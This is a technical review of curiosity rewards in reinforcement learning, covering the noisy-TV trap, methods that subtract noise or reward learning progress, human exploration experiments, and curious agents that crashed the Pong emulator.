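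*Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* compares several recent curiosity bonuses using a single learning algorithm, Rainbow. The newer bonuses brought no significant improvement in Montezuma's Revenge or the other hard games. In games where exploration is easy, bonuses could lower the score, sometimes below that of an agent that explores only by taking occasional random actions. When a paper introduces a bonus and reports a high score, much of that score may therefore come from the learning algorithm and the amount of training.

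### The television that the agent carries

Sticky actions are a mild kind of noise because they determine only which of several familiar views comes next. With white noise, practically every frame is new. The target's output for each frame is fixed, but the predictor has to estimate it without having trained on that frame.

The predictor could guess well if it had learned a rule that covers all noise images. If the target network only multiplied each of n pixels by a fixed weight and added up the results, the predictor could work out every weight from n sufficiently different frames and would make no error on any later frame, including noise. Real target networks are nonlinear, which rules out this shortcut. Le and colleagues point out that copying such a network may take many more examples than learning to reproduce the image itself.

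One test of RND used a 3D maze with a random layout, where the agent carries the television. The agent can turn left, turn right, move forward or watch television, and watching fills its view with white noise. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching a red box. After 4 million training steps, PPO with no curiosity reward averaged 0.85 over five runs. RND did worse, at roughly 0.7, a figure inferred from the 25% improvement that the researchers report for their own method. A bonus for disagreement between several models didn't beat plain PPO either.

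Le and colleagues also compared the curiosity reward at seven moments in an episode. Two showed noise, three showed ordinary walls and two showed the red box. RND gave the highest rewards for the noise. But plain PPO already found the box most of the time, so this maze mainly measures how much harm a curiosity reward does rather than how much it could help.

Their own method adds a memory to RND. It treats the predictor's mistake as a list of numbers, one for each difference between the two networks' outputs, and trains another network to rebuild that list. The reward is the error in the rebuilt list, so repeating the same kind of mistake stops earning the agent much. The researchers think that, with white noise, this network learns to copy some of the numbers directly from its input to its output, which lets it partly rebuild even new mistakes. The agent with the memory scored 0.9 and watched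 less television, although noise still earned it the most reward of the seven moments. When the researchers replaced the memory with a simple count of past mistakes, the agent did much worse, probably because white noise keeps producing new ones.

Other tests found the same weakness in RND. In *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (2021), Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues gave agents in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders an extra action that replaced the next frame with random photographs. RND agents got stuck using it. The researchers suggest that RND can escape a trap only if the trap doesn't contain too many new images. In a small grid maze, Jarrett and colleagues found that RND coped well with blocks that moved at random but did much worse when one of the agent's actions produced random pixels. Each group was comparing RND with its own method, so each had a reason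 to want RND to do badly. Still, poor tuning is unlikely to explain the result, because it appeared in such different environments.

RND also has weaknesses unrelated to noise. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) notes that RND needs a suitable initialization of its random network and that its reward disappears as the predictor improves. Jarrett and colleagues saw the second problem when they ran their maze without noise. The RND agent explored the whole maze, then stopped because nothing in it was new any more. RND also scores each observation by itself, so a familiar observation earns little reward even when it appears where the agent had good reason to expect something else.

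*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) also changes the target network, drawing its output from a normal distribution. This reintroduces randomness that the original design had removed from the target. The change is meant to make the bonus more consistent and allow an exact analysis of how it shrinks, not to resist noisy observations. The analysis assumes that the distributions for different states are independent, which, according to the paper, may not hold for states that look alike.

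### Subtracting the expected noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues kept the forward model but had it make a second prediction, namely how large its own error would be. For each pixel, or other number in the observation, the model outputs an expected value ŝ and a variance σ̂². The agent's reward is

$$r^{i}_t = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\Big[\big(s_{t+1,j}-\hat s_{t+1,j}\big)^2 - \eta\,\hat\sigma^2_{t+1,j}\Big]$$

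where D is the number of pixels and η sets how much of the predicted variance to subtract. Take a pixel that is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability. The best forecast is 0.5, and its squared error is 0.25 every time, so ordinary prediction error pays 0.25 forever. Once the model has learned that the variance is 0.25, the reward with η at 1 is zero.

Nobody tells the model how noisy each pixel is. It learns this from a training loss, which for one pixel is

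$$L = \frac{(s-\hat s)^2}{2\hat\sigma^2} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\log\hat\sigma^2$$

Predicting a larger variance, which expresses more uncertainty, shrinks the first term and so reduces the penalty for errors, but it also increases the second term. The loss is lowest when the predicted variance equals the average squared error divided by λ, or simply the average squared error when λ is 1.

The researchers chose settings for λ and η that do more than cancel the noise from a television. For the experiments in Mario and Space Invaders, they set λ to 1 and η to 2. Once the model has learned the variance of the black-or-white pixel, its average reward is 0.25 − 2 × 0.25 = −0.25. A fully familiar view earns zero, so these agents would lose reward by watching the television. In a grid world, the researchers set λ to 0.1, which makes the best variance estimate ten times the true variance, and they raised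 any negative reward to zero.

The idea comes partly from neuroscience. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that acetylcholine, a brain chemical, signals uncertainty that an animal can't reduce. They propose an experiment in which a mouse in a virtual corridor can trigger a jump to either a fixed place or a random one. If they are right, the acetylcholine signal should stay high for the random jump even after long practice, whereas a signal for reducible uncertainty should fall for both jumps.

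### Tests with digits, mazes and games

The simplest test had no agent, only a network trained on pairs of handwritten digits. A zero was always followed by the same image of a zero, and a one was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. With ordinary squared error, the reward for the random pairs stayed much higher than for the predictable ones. With the variance subtracted, the two rewards became equal.

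The grid world had four or six rooms. One action, which otherwise did nothing, filled about half of the agent's next observation with random values. Without this action, the agent rewarded for ordinary prediction error and the agent that subtracted the variance both visited more different states than an agent without curiosity. When the action was available, the agent with ordinary prediction error visited far fewer states, while the agent that subtracted the variance was almost unaffected.

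In Mario and Space Invaders, the agents trained on curiosity reward alone. With the random photographs available, the new method did better than RND, inverse-dynamics features and ordinary pixel prediction. Without the photographs, RND and inverse-dynamics features did better than both methods that predict pixels. A designer who didn't expect a television therefore had no reason to choose that version of the new method. The same group's version from a year later, *How to Stay Curious While Avoiding Noisy TVs Using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2022), stresses that noise can trap several methods that researchers had thought immune.

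The group also found a trap in an ordinary Atari game. In Bank Heist, the player drives through a maze, robs banks and drops dynamite to destroy police cars. Each time the car enters a new maze, the banks appear in random places, and it is hard to predict when the dynamite will explode. An agent with inverse-dynamics features kept driving in and out of the maze and dropping dynamite. This happened to raise its score, because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, but as its score rose, it covered less of the maze. When the researchers subtracted the predicted variance, the agent visited more of the maze and scored fewer points.

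This result casts doubt on the game score as a measure of exploration, since the agent that was stuck got the better score.

### Hard problems that look like noise

The predicted variance covers all of the model's errors, whatever their cause. Mavor-Parker and colleagues divide the expected error into a part due to noise, a part due to the limits of the model and a part that depends on which data the model was trained on. A curious agent should seek out the last part. But if a model is too simple or learns slowly, its errors stay large for a long time, and it can lower its training loss by predicting a large variance. The reward then disappears even though the subject is learnable.

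An agent that subtracts the predicted variance might soon stop firing the gun in DeepMind Lab, even though Savinov and Lillicrap thought the gun's effects were learnable in principle. This would be an improvement in those mazes, but the agent could also abandon a complicated machine that it needs to understand. It would then collect no more data about the machine and never find out that the machine's behaviour follows a rule.

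The training loss can make the problem worse, because its gradient with respect to the forecast is (ŝ − s)/σ̂². If the predicted variance is 100 times larger, the same error changes the forecast 100 times less, so the model learns most slowly where it already predicts the most noise.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not separate noise cleanly from other errors, and that variance estimates can be unreliable for unfamiliar data, which an exploring agent is supposed to find. Their main experiments don't include a choice between noise and something difficult but learnable. The closest evidence comes from Mario and Space Invaders without a television, where the method did nearly as well as ordinary pixel prediction. It can't have ignored much that mattered in those games, but they may not contain much that is difficult but learnable.

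### Explaining the outcome afterwards

Jarrett and colleagues propose that an agent should earn a curiosity reward only if an outcome still doesn't make sense in hindsight. Suppose someone bets that a hidden die will show a six, and loses. They could not have predicted the loss, but afterwards they can infer that the die showed a number from one to five, which explains the loss to anyone who knows the rules of the game.

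The method, Curiosity in Hindsight, works as follows:

1. The agent takes an action and observes the outcome.
2. One network, the generator, looks at the earlier situation, the action and the outcome, and produces a list of numbers z.
3. A second network, the reconstructor, receives the earlier situation, the action and z, and tries to rebuild the outcome.
4. A third network, the critic, looks for any connection between z and the earlier situation or the action. Training pushes the generator to avoid such a connection.

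The reward has two parts:

$$r^{i}_t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\big\|x_{t+1} - h(x_t, a_t, z_{t+1})\big\|_2^2 + \log\frac{p(z_{t+1}\mid x_t,a_t)}{p(z_{t+1})}$$

Here h is the reconstructor and λ weights the two parts. This λ is unrelated to the one in the variance loss. The second part measures how much information z contains about the situation and the action. The critic can only estimate this amount, which it does by comparing the real z with others taken from different moments. In the experiments the second part stayed close to zero, so nearly all the reward came from the reconstruction error.

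Without the critic, z could simply copy the outcome. The reconstructor would then succeed everywhere, the reward would drop to zero, and the agent would have no reason to explore. The critic restricts z to what the agent could not have worked out in advance. When an agent switches a television to a random channel, z can record which channel came up, so the reconstructor can easily reconstruct the picture. When the agent opens a door to a new room, the room's contents depend on which door it opened, so z should not include them. The agent keeps earning a reward until the reconstructor has learned the contents.

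Jarrett and colleagues prove that, for a small enough λ, the reward is never less than the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities of the next observation and the model's probabilities. The reward therefore stays positive as long as the model has something left to learn. It falls to zero when all the networks reach their best possible settings, whereas ordinary prediction error falls only to the level of the noise. The second half of the proof assumes the networks can represent the true solution, which nobody can guarantee for a complex world.

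### Results with and without noise

The researchers added their method to BYOL-Explore, a strong curiosity method from 2022 that predicts features of future observations and learns those features as it goes. They call the combination BYOL-Hindsight. They ran each method three times in a small grid maze, where four blocks divided the route into stages. The agent saw only the 25 squares around it and received no task reward.

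| Noise in the maze | BYOL-Explore | RND | BYOL-Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Explores the whole maze | Explores it, then loses interest | Explores the whole maze |
| Blocks move at random | Gets little further than halfway | Explores the whole maze | Explores the whole maze |
| Random pixels on a quarter of the frames | Does worse than with moving blocks | Does worse than with moving blocks | Explores the whole maze, slightly later |
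| Random pixels whenever the agent chooses to wait | Gets stuck at once | Explores much less | As good as without noise |

The last row repeats the maze television setup. Much as expected, BYOL-Explore kept waiting because that produced more noise. RND did worse with this noise than with noise at random times, which left three quarters of the frames clear.

In Montezuma's Revenge without sticky actions, BYOL-Hindsight explored as well as BYOL-Explore, so the extra networks didn't visibly hurt exploration when there was little noise to remove. With sticky actions and no task reward, BYOL-Explore made no progress, while BYOL-Hindsight found most of the rooms. Sticky actions still reduced the number of rooms BYOL-Hindsight found by about a quarter and its score by about three quarters. Jarrett and colleagues explain that the method can remove noise from the reward but can't make the game easier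 to play. An agent that sometimes repeats a jump by accident dies more often and spends more time in the early rooms.

They also tried noise that is harder to ignore, adding a random amount to every pixel of the game screen and letting these amounts drift over time. Some actions caused small changes in the noise and others caused larger ones. BYOL-Explore performed much worse with this noise, while BYOL-Hindsight was less affected. On the ten hardest exploration games with sticky actions, BYOL-Hindsight outperformed BYOL-Explore in a large majority, but they ran each method only once per game, so the results for individual games are weak evidence.

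The Bank Heist results are harder to interpret. BYOL-Hindsight scored far more points than BYOL-Explore, and the researchers took this as a sign of better exploration. But Mavor-Parker and colleagues had found that an agent stuck in the trap in the same game could score more points than one that explored. The higher score is consistent with BYOL-Hindsight escaping the trap, but confirming that would require measuring where the car went.

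To check what z contained, Jarrett and colleagues placed a strip of random grey patches at the bottom of the screen, with probabilities that depended on the agent's last action. A network that received only z could not rebuild the game or the strip. A network that received both z and the action rebuilt the strip well but still failed on the rest of the picture, as expected if z holds little besides the random part. In Montezuma's Revenge, some information about the situation leaked into z, though the critic kept most of it out.

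### How much the hindsight can absorb

The method depends on how much information z can hold. If z is too small for the randomness in the world, the reconstructor can't account for all of it, and the remainder can still trap the agent. If z is very large, the generator may take longer to learn to keep it free of information about the situation and the action. The researchers used a z of 256 numbers in every experiment and did not tune its size. Nobody usually knows what size a new environment would need.

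A pattern that the model is too weak to represent acts like noise. Jarrett and colleagues explain that this matters most when the errors are concentrated in a few places, because the agent can get stuck there. They expect hindsight to help with this too, since the hindsight representation z can absorb part of what the model fails to predict.

The same property brings back the risk of using predicted variance. If a pattern is too hard for the reconstructor and the critic can't detect it either, the generator can put the result into z and the error disappears. The agent then stops earning a reward for something it could have learned with a better model or more time. Both methods use the model's current errors to estimate what is learnable. Two other methods, Learning Progress Monitoring and Curiosity-Critic, return to Schmidhuber's 1991 proposal and measure whether those errors are getting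 smaller.

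## Rewarding learning progress, in machines and in people

An agent rewarded for improving its predictions should stop seeking out noise, because its average error there stops falling. But the agent observes only individual errors, not their average, and individual errors rise and fall by chance.

Suppose a pixel is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability, and a model already makes the best forecast, 0.5. After each observation, the model moves its forecast a tenth of the way towards the observed value. If the pixel is white, the forecast rises from 0.5 to 0.55. A designer could score this update in two ways.

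One way to measure progress is to test the forecasts from before and after the update on the observation that caused it. The squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.2025, so the agent gets a reward of 0.0475. A black pixel would have given the same reward, since the forecast would have moved to 0.45. Every update looks like progress because the model has just moved towards the observation that tests it. With this learning rule, the reward is always 19% of the squared error before the update, so it is a smaller version of the prediction-error reward and also rewards the agent for watching noise.

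The other is to test both forecasts on the next observation. If that pixel is white, the agent earns 0.0475, and if it is black, the agent loses 0.0525. The average is −0.0025, close to zero as it should be, but each reward is about 20 times as large and its sign depends on chance. If the designer replaces negative rewards with zero, the average rises to 0.024, and the agent again earns a steady reward for watching noise.

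Averaging over many observations would remove the effect of luck, but the model keeps changing while the observations are being collected. Learning Progress Monitoring and Curiosity-Critic each train a second network to estimate the average.

### How Learning Progress Monitoring works

Hou and colleagues define the noisy TV with the formula from the first section, o′ = g(s′, a) + ε. When the noise ε is large enough to make up most of what the agent observes, rewards for novelty or prediction error follow the noise. The definition covers both a television that is already on and one that the agent switches on with a remote control. It fits the second case only loosely, because the formula adds noise to a predictable view, whereas in the researchers' own tests of that case a random picture replaces the whole view.

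The method uses a dynamics model, which predicts the next observation, and an error model, which predicts how wrong the dynamics model will be. It works as follows:

1. The agent takes an action and observes the result.
2. The algorithm computes ℓ, the logarithm of the dynamics model's mean squared error on this result.
3. It stores the transition in one memory. It stores the situation, the action and ℓ in another, a queue that holds a fixed number of recent errors.
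4. The agent receives the reward below, or zero if the queue is not yet full.
5. The policy learns from the task reward plus β times this reward.
6. Every N steps, the dynamics model trains on the stored transitions and the error model trains on the stored errors.

$$r^{i}_t = h(o_t, a_t) - \ell_t$$

The errors in the queue date from before the latest update of the dynamics model, so the error model h estimates what the previous version's error would have been. The reward is this estimate minus the current version's actual error. For static, the two are equal on average. The algorithm also scores each observation before the dynamics model trains on it, which avoids the false progress in the first way of scoring the pixel.

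Because of the logarithm, the reward depends on the ratio of the two errors. Halving an error gives a reward of log 2, about 0.69, whether the error was large or tiny.

### What the theory establishes

Hou and colleagues connect their reward to information gain. They assume that the data's probability under a model depends only on the model's mean squared error, and they prove that

$$r^{i} \ge \frac{1}{c}\,\mathrm{IG}$$

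where c is a positive constant, equal to n/2 for n observations with Gaussian noise. In this theorem, the reward is the average log error under the agent's old beliefs minus the log error of the model that best fits the new data. The proof combines two facts. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, and the best-fitting model fits the data at least as well as the average model under the new beliefs. Hou and colleagues also prove that the reward is zero whenever the information gain is zero and, under a further condition, that the reverse holds.

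They call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but a lower bound doesn't establish that. One observation could earn a higher reward than another and still carry less information.

A second theorem, meant to justify the error model, states that comparing the new model with a single old model instead of an average can give a negative reward even when the agent has gained information. The proof requires an old model that fits the new data better than the new model does. This can happen with neural networks, which only approximate the best fit, but not if the new model is the best fit available, as the paper recommends. A practical argument for the error model is stronger, namely that it averages out luck. The experiments don't measure how much it helps, because none of the six rival methods rewards improvement.

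### Tests with and without noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues' digit test always pairs a zero with the same image and pairs a one with a random digit. The rewards for both kinds of pair fell to zero after about 150 steps. Subtracting the predicted variance brought the rewards to zero after about 400 steps, and until then the rewards for the two kinds differed. Jiang and colleagues' temporal-distance bonus kept giving the random pairs a higher reward.

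The next test used a 3D maze of three rooms with 2,176 places to visit and no task reward. One version had no noise, one had a wall of random pixels in the middle room, and one replaced the agent's view with a random photograph whenever it chose to stand still. Over ten runs each, agents with Learning Progress Monitoring visited the most places in the two noisy versions, 1,434 and 1,340. The paper claims the best result in all three versions, but its figure shows the temporal-distance bonus ahead in the noise-free maze, with 1,276 places. The paper's overall average implies about 1,269 for Learning Progress Monitoring there, so the two were nearly equal.

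The harm is clearer in a version of Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. The agent could freeze the car and receive random numbers as its observation. Hou and colleagues divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many each agent reached, averaging over five runs.

| Curiosity reward | Bins reached without noise | Bins reached with noise on demand |
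|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Disagreement between several models | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| Temporal-distance bonus | 82.2 | 53.5 |
| Bonus based on a learned distance between states | 89.2 | 32.5 |
| Random network distillation | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| Error minus predicted variance | 33.0 | 13.2 |
| Error on inverse-dynamics features | 90.9 | 12.8 |

Learning Progress Monitoring explored the most with noise, but four of its six rivals explored more than it did without noise. Its lead over model disagreement with noise was 6 points, and its results varied by about 15 points between runs, so five runs are too few to settle which of the two is better. The inverse-dynamics agent's drop from 91 to 13 is far too large to be chance.

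On Atari games, Learning Progress Monitoring scored highest in four of six tests. In the noisy versions, a random photograph replaced the screen when the agent stood still. This lowered the method's score by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and hardly changed it in Ms. Pac-Man. The bonus based on a learned distance scored highest in the normal version of Space Invaders but lost its entire score in the noisy one. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent using Learning Progress Monitoring began to score within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed at least twice as many.

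Noise therefore reduces the performance of Learning Progress Monitoring only a little, but the method can be a poor choice in an environment without noise. One likely reason is that an agent has to visit a place, update its model and visit again before it can measure progress there, while it can receive a reward for error or novelty on the first visit.

### Estimating the error that will remain

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, raise another objection to one-step improvement. It measures improvement only on the latest observation, but the same update may worsen the model's predictions elsewhere. They would prefer to reward the total fall in error over everything the agent has seen, but this would require testing the model on its whole history after every step.

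The total can be simplified. If the error on one observation goes from 9 to 6 to 4 to 3 over successive updates, the improvements are 3, 2 and 1, and they add up to the first error minus the last. When the agent doesn't discount future rewards, the same cancellation across the whole history gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big(E^{\text{now}}_t-E^{\text{end}}_t\big)$$

where "now" marks the model's error on the observation at step t when the agent makes it, and "end" marks the error on the same observation once training is over. The reward for one step can therefore be the current error minus the error that will remain after training. This is a reward for what the agent still has to learn, and it doesn't depend on past progress. A hard but learnable subject earns it from the first visit.

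Nobody knows the remaining error in advance, so a second network, the critic, estimates it. At each step, the world model makes a prediction, then trains on the actual observation. The critic trains on the world model's error after this update, learning to predict it from the situation and the action. The reward is the error before the update minus the critic's estimate. Bhaskara and Wang expect the critic to learn faster than the world model because the critic only has to learn how hard each prediction is.

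Schmidhuber's two rewards from 1991 are special cases. If the estimated remaining error is always zero, the reward is the prediction error. If the estimate is the error after one update, the reward is the improvement from that update.

### A grid that is half noise

Bhaskara and Wang tested the method on a grid of 30 by 30 cells, each showing the agent 200 black or white pixels. Each cell in the left half has a fixed pattern, and neighbouring cells show shifted copies of each other's patterns, so the model can generalize. In the right half, the pixels are random at every visit. The best forecast there is 0.5 for each pixel, which leaves an error of 0.5 × √200, or about 7.07.

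The agent started on the random side, one step from the boundary, and moved one cell at a time for 35,000 steps. The researchers then measured the model's average error on the 450 learnable cells and repeated the experiment five times. They tested two versions of random network distillation, one that received the cell's coordinates and one that received its pixels.

| Reward | Final error on learnable cells | Share of the last 5,000 steps in the learnable half |
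|---|---|---|
| True remaining error, known in advance | 1.74 | 95% |
| Curiosity-Critic, network | 1.86 | 71% |
| Curiosity-Critic, separate average for each cell | 1.91 | 32% |
| Random network distillation, coordinates | 2.22 | 53% |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 | 43% |
| One-step improvement | 2.94 | 32% |
| Visit count | 5.59 | 59% |
| Random network distillation, pixels | 6.84 | 1% |
| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |

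The agent rewarded for prediction error moved into the random half and stayed there, and its model of the learnable half ended up no better than an untrained one. Random network distillation failed in nearly the same way when it received the pixels, because every random pattern was new to it.

One-step improvement did worse than moving at random. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to its variability, since a single update can greatly reduce the error on any cell, random or not. But their version also tests the model on the observation it has just trained on. As with the single pixel, this would make noise look like progress even without luck. The rewards for noise may be small, but they divided every method's rewards by their typical variation, so small rewards could still affect the agent's behavior.

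This result should not count too heavily against one-step improvement. The grid has no walls and the agent started next to the learnable half, so random movement was bound to take it there often. Bhaskara and Wang expect random movement to do much worse in a maze. The results also overlapped, with one-step improvement winning in one of the five pairs of runs. It still did far better than plain prediction error.

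The grid's layout also helped the critic. The critic receives the row and column of each cell, and every column is either entirely learnable or entirely random, so after a few visits to one cell it can estimate the values of the others in that column. Its estimate for the random half came within 5% of the true value by step 400. The version that keeps a separate average for each cell can't generalize like this. It took 25,300 steps to bring the model's error below 3, compared with 13,400 for the network and 34,400 for one-step improvement.

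The random half also produced unusually steady errors. Any pattern of 200 black or white pixels is the same distance, 7.07, from a forecast of 0.5 for every pixel, so the error hardly varies once the model has found that forecast. With many real sources of noise, the error would sometimes be above the critic's estimate and sometimes below it. Because Bhaskara and Wang replaced negative rewards with zero, the agent would then keep the positive rewards that arise by chance without the negative ones that should cancel them.

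The visit-count agent finished with more than twice the error of the randomly moving agent, even though it spent a larger share of its time in the learnable half, both early and late in training. This is hard to explain, and it counts against Bhaskara and Wang's argument that the agent wasted too much time on random cells. Perhaps the particular mix of cells it visited caused more interference, because training on a random cell also changes the model's predictions for learnable cells in the same row.

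An overestimate by the critic would be harder to correct than an underestimate. If the critic underestimates the noise in a cell, the reward stays high and the agent returns, which gives the critic more data. If it overestimates the remaining error of something learnable, the reward is zero and the agent has no reason to return. The same risk arises when a designer subtracts the predicted variance. Bhaskara and Wang regard this risk partly as an advantage, since a limited model shouldn't spend its time on things it can't learn. They haven't yet tried the method outside this grid, and they left out rewards that need several models.

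### Forgetting in order to relearn

An agent might also earn learning progress by forgetting something and learning it again. Suppose its error on a task falls from 4 to 1 as it learns and goes back up to 4 as it forgets. If the reward is the fall in error, with an equal penalty for any rise, the agent gains 3 by learning and loses 3 by forgetting. An agent that has mastered the task gains nothing from this cycle, and with discounting it loses, because the penalty comes first. But each cycle earns 3 if the designer replaces negative rewards with zero, and 6 if the reward is the absolute change in error.

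Absolute changes are common, and for good reason. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that an agent should explore more when its predictions get worse, because the task may have changed or the agent may have started to forget it. With signed changes, the agent would avoid the task just when it needs more practice. They point to an earlier experiment in which people made exploratory responses 5% of the time in a stable task and 40% shortly after the task changed. They also note that researchers haven't agreed on a single formula for learning progress.

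In practice, agents that seek learning progress do return to skills they have partly forgotten. In *CURIOUS* (2018), an agent practised four skills, such as reaching for a cube, pushing it and picking it up. After about 80,000 episodes it had partly forgotten one of them because it had been practising the others. This raised the measured learning progress for that skill, so the agent went back to it. The paper presents this as an advantage, which it is for someone who wants a robot with all four skills.

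Rewards for prediction error have a similar problem. *Never Forget* (2019) tracked the bonuses that an agent with Pathak and colleagues' curiosity module received across a game map, and found sudden increases on paths the agent had already explored. *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity* (2023) explains that such methods are based on the assumption that the reward for a place only falls. Standard tests may hide the problem by repeatedly returning the agent to the start, which refreshes its memory. Curiosity-Critic's reward should have the same problem, since forgetting raises the current error above the estimated remaining error and the agent is not penalized for the rise.

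In all these cases the forgetting was a side effect of training. None of the experiments tested whether an agent would learn to neglect a skill because relearning it earns a reward, so deliberate forgetting remains a conjecture. The agent would have to connect a reward with neglect that began much earlier. The agent in *CURIOUS* chose skills by their recent learning progress, so it could not plan a cycle of neglect and relearning. A stronger planner with an absolute-value reward could plan one and would have an incentive to do so.

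Because Learning Progress Monitoring uses the logarithm of the error, an agent could also keep collecting reward for ever finer predictions of a blank wall. Every update that halves the model's error gives a reward of 0.69, even when the error is already too small to matter. This didn't happen in the digit test, where the reward for the predictable pairs fell to zero. Noise can't produce endless reward this way because its prediction error has a lower limit.

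### People choosing what to practise

Hou and colleagues cite research on people to support their method. They write that people naturally monitor their learning progress and that this strategy is inherently robust to noisy TVs. The experiment they cite supports the first claim better than the second.

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) recruited 400 people online and analysed the data of 382. The participants met four families of monsters and guessed which of two foods each monster liked, learning after every guess whether they were right. In the easiest family, the monsters differed in one feature, which determined the food. In the second, one of two features mattered, and in the third, the food depended on a combination of both. In the fourth, the food was random. After 15 compulsory trials with each family, the participants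 had 250 trials in which they could choose any family.

The researchers told 196 participants to learn as much as possible about all four families and said there would be a test at the end. The other 186 received no goal. Having a goal made a large difference to how long participants spent on the random family.

| Family | Told to learn | No goal |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| One relevant feature out of two | 19.3% | 21.4% |
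| Combination of two features | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Random | 36.9% | 23.4% |

People without a goal spent about 25% of their time on the random family, the share an even split would give, and favoured the easiest family. People who were trying to learn spent more time on the random family than on any other. They had a reason to persist, since they expected a test on all four families and nobody had told them that one was random. To a learner, a random rule and a hard rule both look like a run of wrong guesses. The people trying to learn also learned more overall, with 88 of them mastering all three learnable families, compared with 52 of those without a goal.

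To find out what guided the choices, Ten and colleagues fitted a model in which the appeal of each family depended on the share of correct guesses over the last 15 trials with it and on learning progress. They defined learning progress as the absolute difference between the share of correct guesses in the first ten and the last nine of those trials. The model with both quantities fitted best for more than 70% of the participants in each group, even after a penalty for the extra term. People therefore seem to respond to changes in their performance as well as to its level.

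Some participants mainly followed learning progress, while others mainly chose families where they often guessed wrong. The second group increasingly chose the random family after about 80 trials. By the end, 64% of those who followed progress had mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who sought difficulty. The two groups differed to begin with, so this doesn't prove that following progress caused the better results.

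The measure of progress is also less immune to noise than the theory suggests. Someone who guesses at random will have lucky and unlucky stretches, and over 15 trials luck alone produces an average absolute difference of about 14 percentage points. A perfectly mastered family gives zero, so a person who followed this measure exactly would choose the random family over one they had already mastered.

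In two other experiments, learning progress guided people's choices. In Poli, Meyer and colleagues' *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, people stayed longer with a sequence of events while they were still getting better at predicting it. In Poli, Meyer and colleagues' (2024) *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, 102 children playing a hiding game preferred characters who were newer to them and offered more learning progress. Every pattern in these experiments was partly predictable, so the experiments don't show what people do when one option is pure noise.

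### People in a world with a random region

In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) built an environment much closer to the maze television. Participants moved through a network of 61 images by clicking one of three disks under each image. Six images formed a path to the goals, and two were traps that led back to the beginning. Under the fourth image on the path, one disk led to one of 50 other images, chosen at random. Under each of those 50 images, one disk always led back to the path and the other two led to another random image.

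The participants had to reach a goal five times. They knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the researchers had made two of them practically impossible to reach, so each participant kept finding the same one. The researchers analysed data from 57 of the 63 participants: 21 whose goal was worth 2 francs, 19 with 3 francs and 17 with 4 francs.

During the first search, people learned to avoid the traps and spent more and more time in the random region. After they found the goal once, those with the 2-franc goal explored the most, which made sense because they knew better goals existed. But they searched just as long in the later rounds as in the earlier ones, although the random region never led anywhere new. Even some of the people with the 4-franc goal kept returning to the random region, although they had no money to gain.

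Poor memory doesn't explain this well. At the end, participants each drew a map of the connections between the images. Each link on the path from the traps to the last image before the goal appeared in at least 75% of the maps, and 30 of the 57 participants drew the whole path correctly.

The researchers then compared four learning programs as models of the participants' choices. The programs differed only in their intrinsic reward, which was novelty, information gain, surprise or nothing. Novelty fitted best in all three groups, with information gain second overall. The novelty program predicted more than 40% of individual choices in the first round and more than 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing. *Novelty is not surprise*, an earlier paper by the same research group, had also favoured novelty, in an environment without a random region.

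Modirshanechi and colleagues caution that the winning model, which has 27 adjustable parameters, is a summary of the data and may not match how people actually think. The experiment also lasted only five rounds, and the random region had 50 images, so a participant could keep finding relatively unfamiliar ones for a long time. The results therefore can't show whether people would eventually have stopped seeking out the images, as a count-based agent does when they repeat.

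The findings seem to contradict a long-standing belief that people are immune to the noisy-TV problem. The researchers point out that each click showed participants a new, recognizable picture, as changing the channel does, rather than static. They compare this to people scrolling through videos on social media when they have something better to do.

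## Exploration that breaks the environment or the agent

An agent stuck in front of a noisy TV mostly wastes its time. In other experiments, a curiosity reward led agents to break the program they were playing in or to stay close to things that could kill them.

### Two curious players in Pong

In Atari Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the other misses. Normally one player is a program with a fixed strategy. In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues gave both paddles to curious players to see how much a curious agent's behavior depended on that opponent. The two players shared the early layers of a single network, and the reward was again prediction error. Because the same agent played both sides, the score was not a useful measure, so the researchers tracked how long the games lasted.

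The rallies got longer until they reached a limit in the emulator, the program that imitates the Atari console. After a certain number of steps, the emulator began to cycle through random background colours and stopped responding to the players' actions, which crashed the policy.

The paper gives no evidence that the agents were trying to crash the emulator. The rallies were already getting longer before any game reached the limit, so the reward for prediction error is enough to explain how the agents reached it. Nobody had planned for games that long. The random colours may also have produced some curiosity reward, as the television channels did, but the paper doesn't report what the agents earned after the emulator failed.

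A single curiosity-driven agent showed the same tendency in ordinary Pong. Its games kept getting longer after its score levelled off, and Burda and colleagues concluded that it was maximizing the number of bounces rather than points.

### Death as a boring transition

Most learning algorithms receive a signal when a game ends and count no reward beyond it. Burda and colleagues withheld this signal because, with it, an agent can score well in Breakout when its only reward is 1 for every step it stays alive. Without the signal, the agent's expected future reward includes rewards from the next game. Burda and colleagues explain that dying is then a step like any other, and the agent has a reason to avoid it only when what follows is dull.

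The agents avoided dying. Death returned them to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well, so it gave them little curiosity reward. In Breakout, losing the last life also restores the full wall of bricks, the most familiar pattern in the game.

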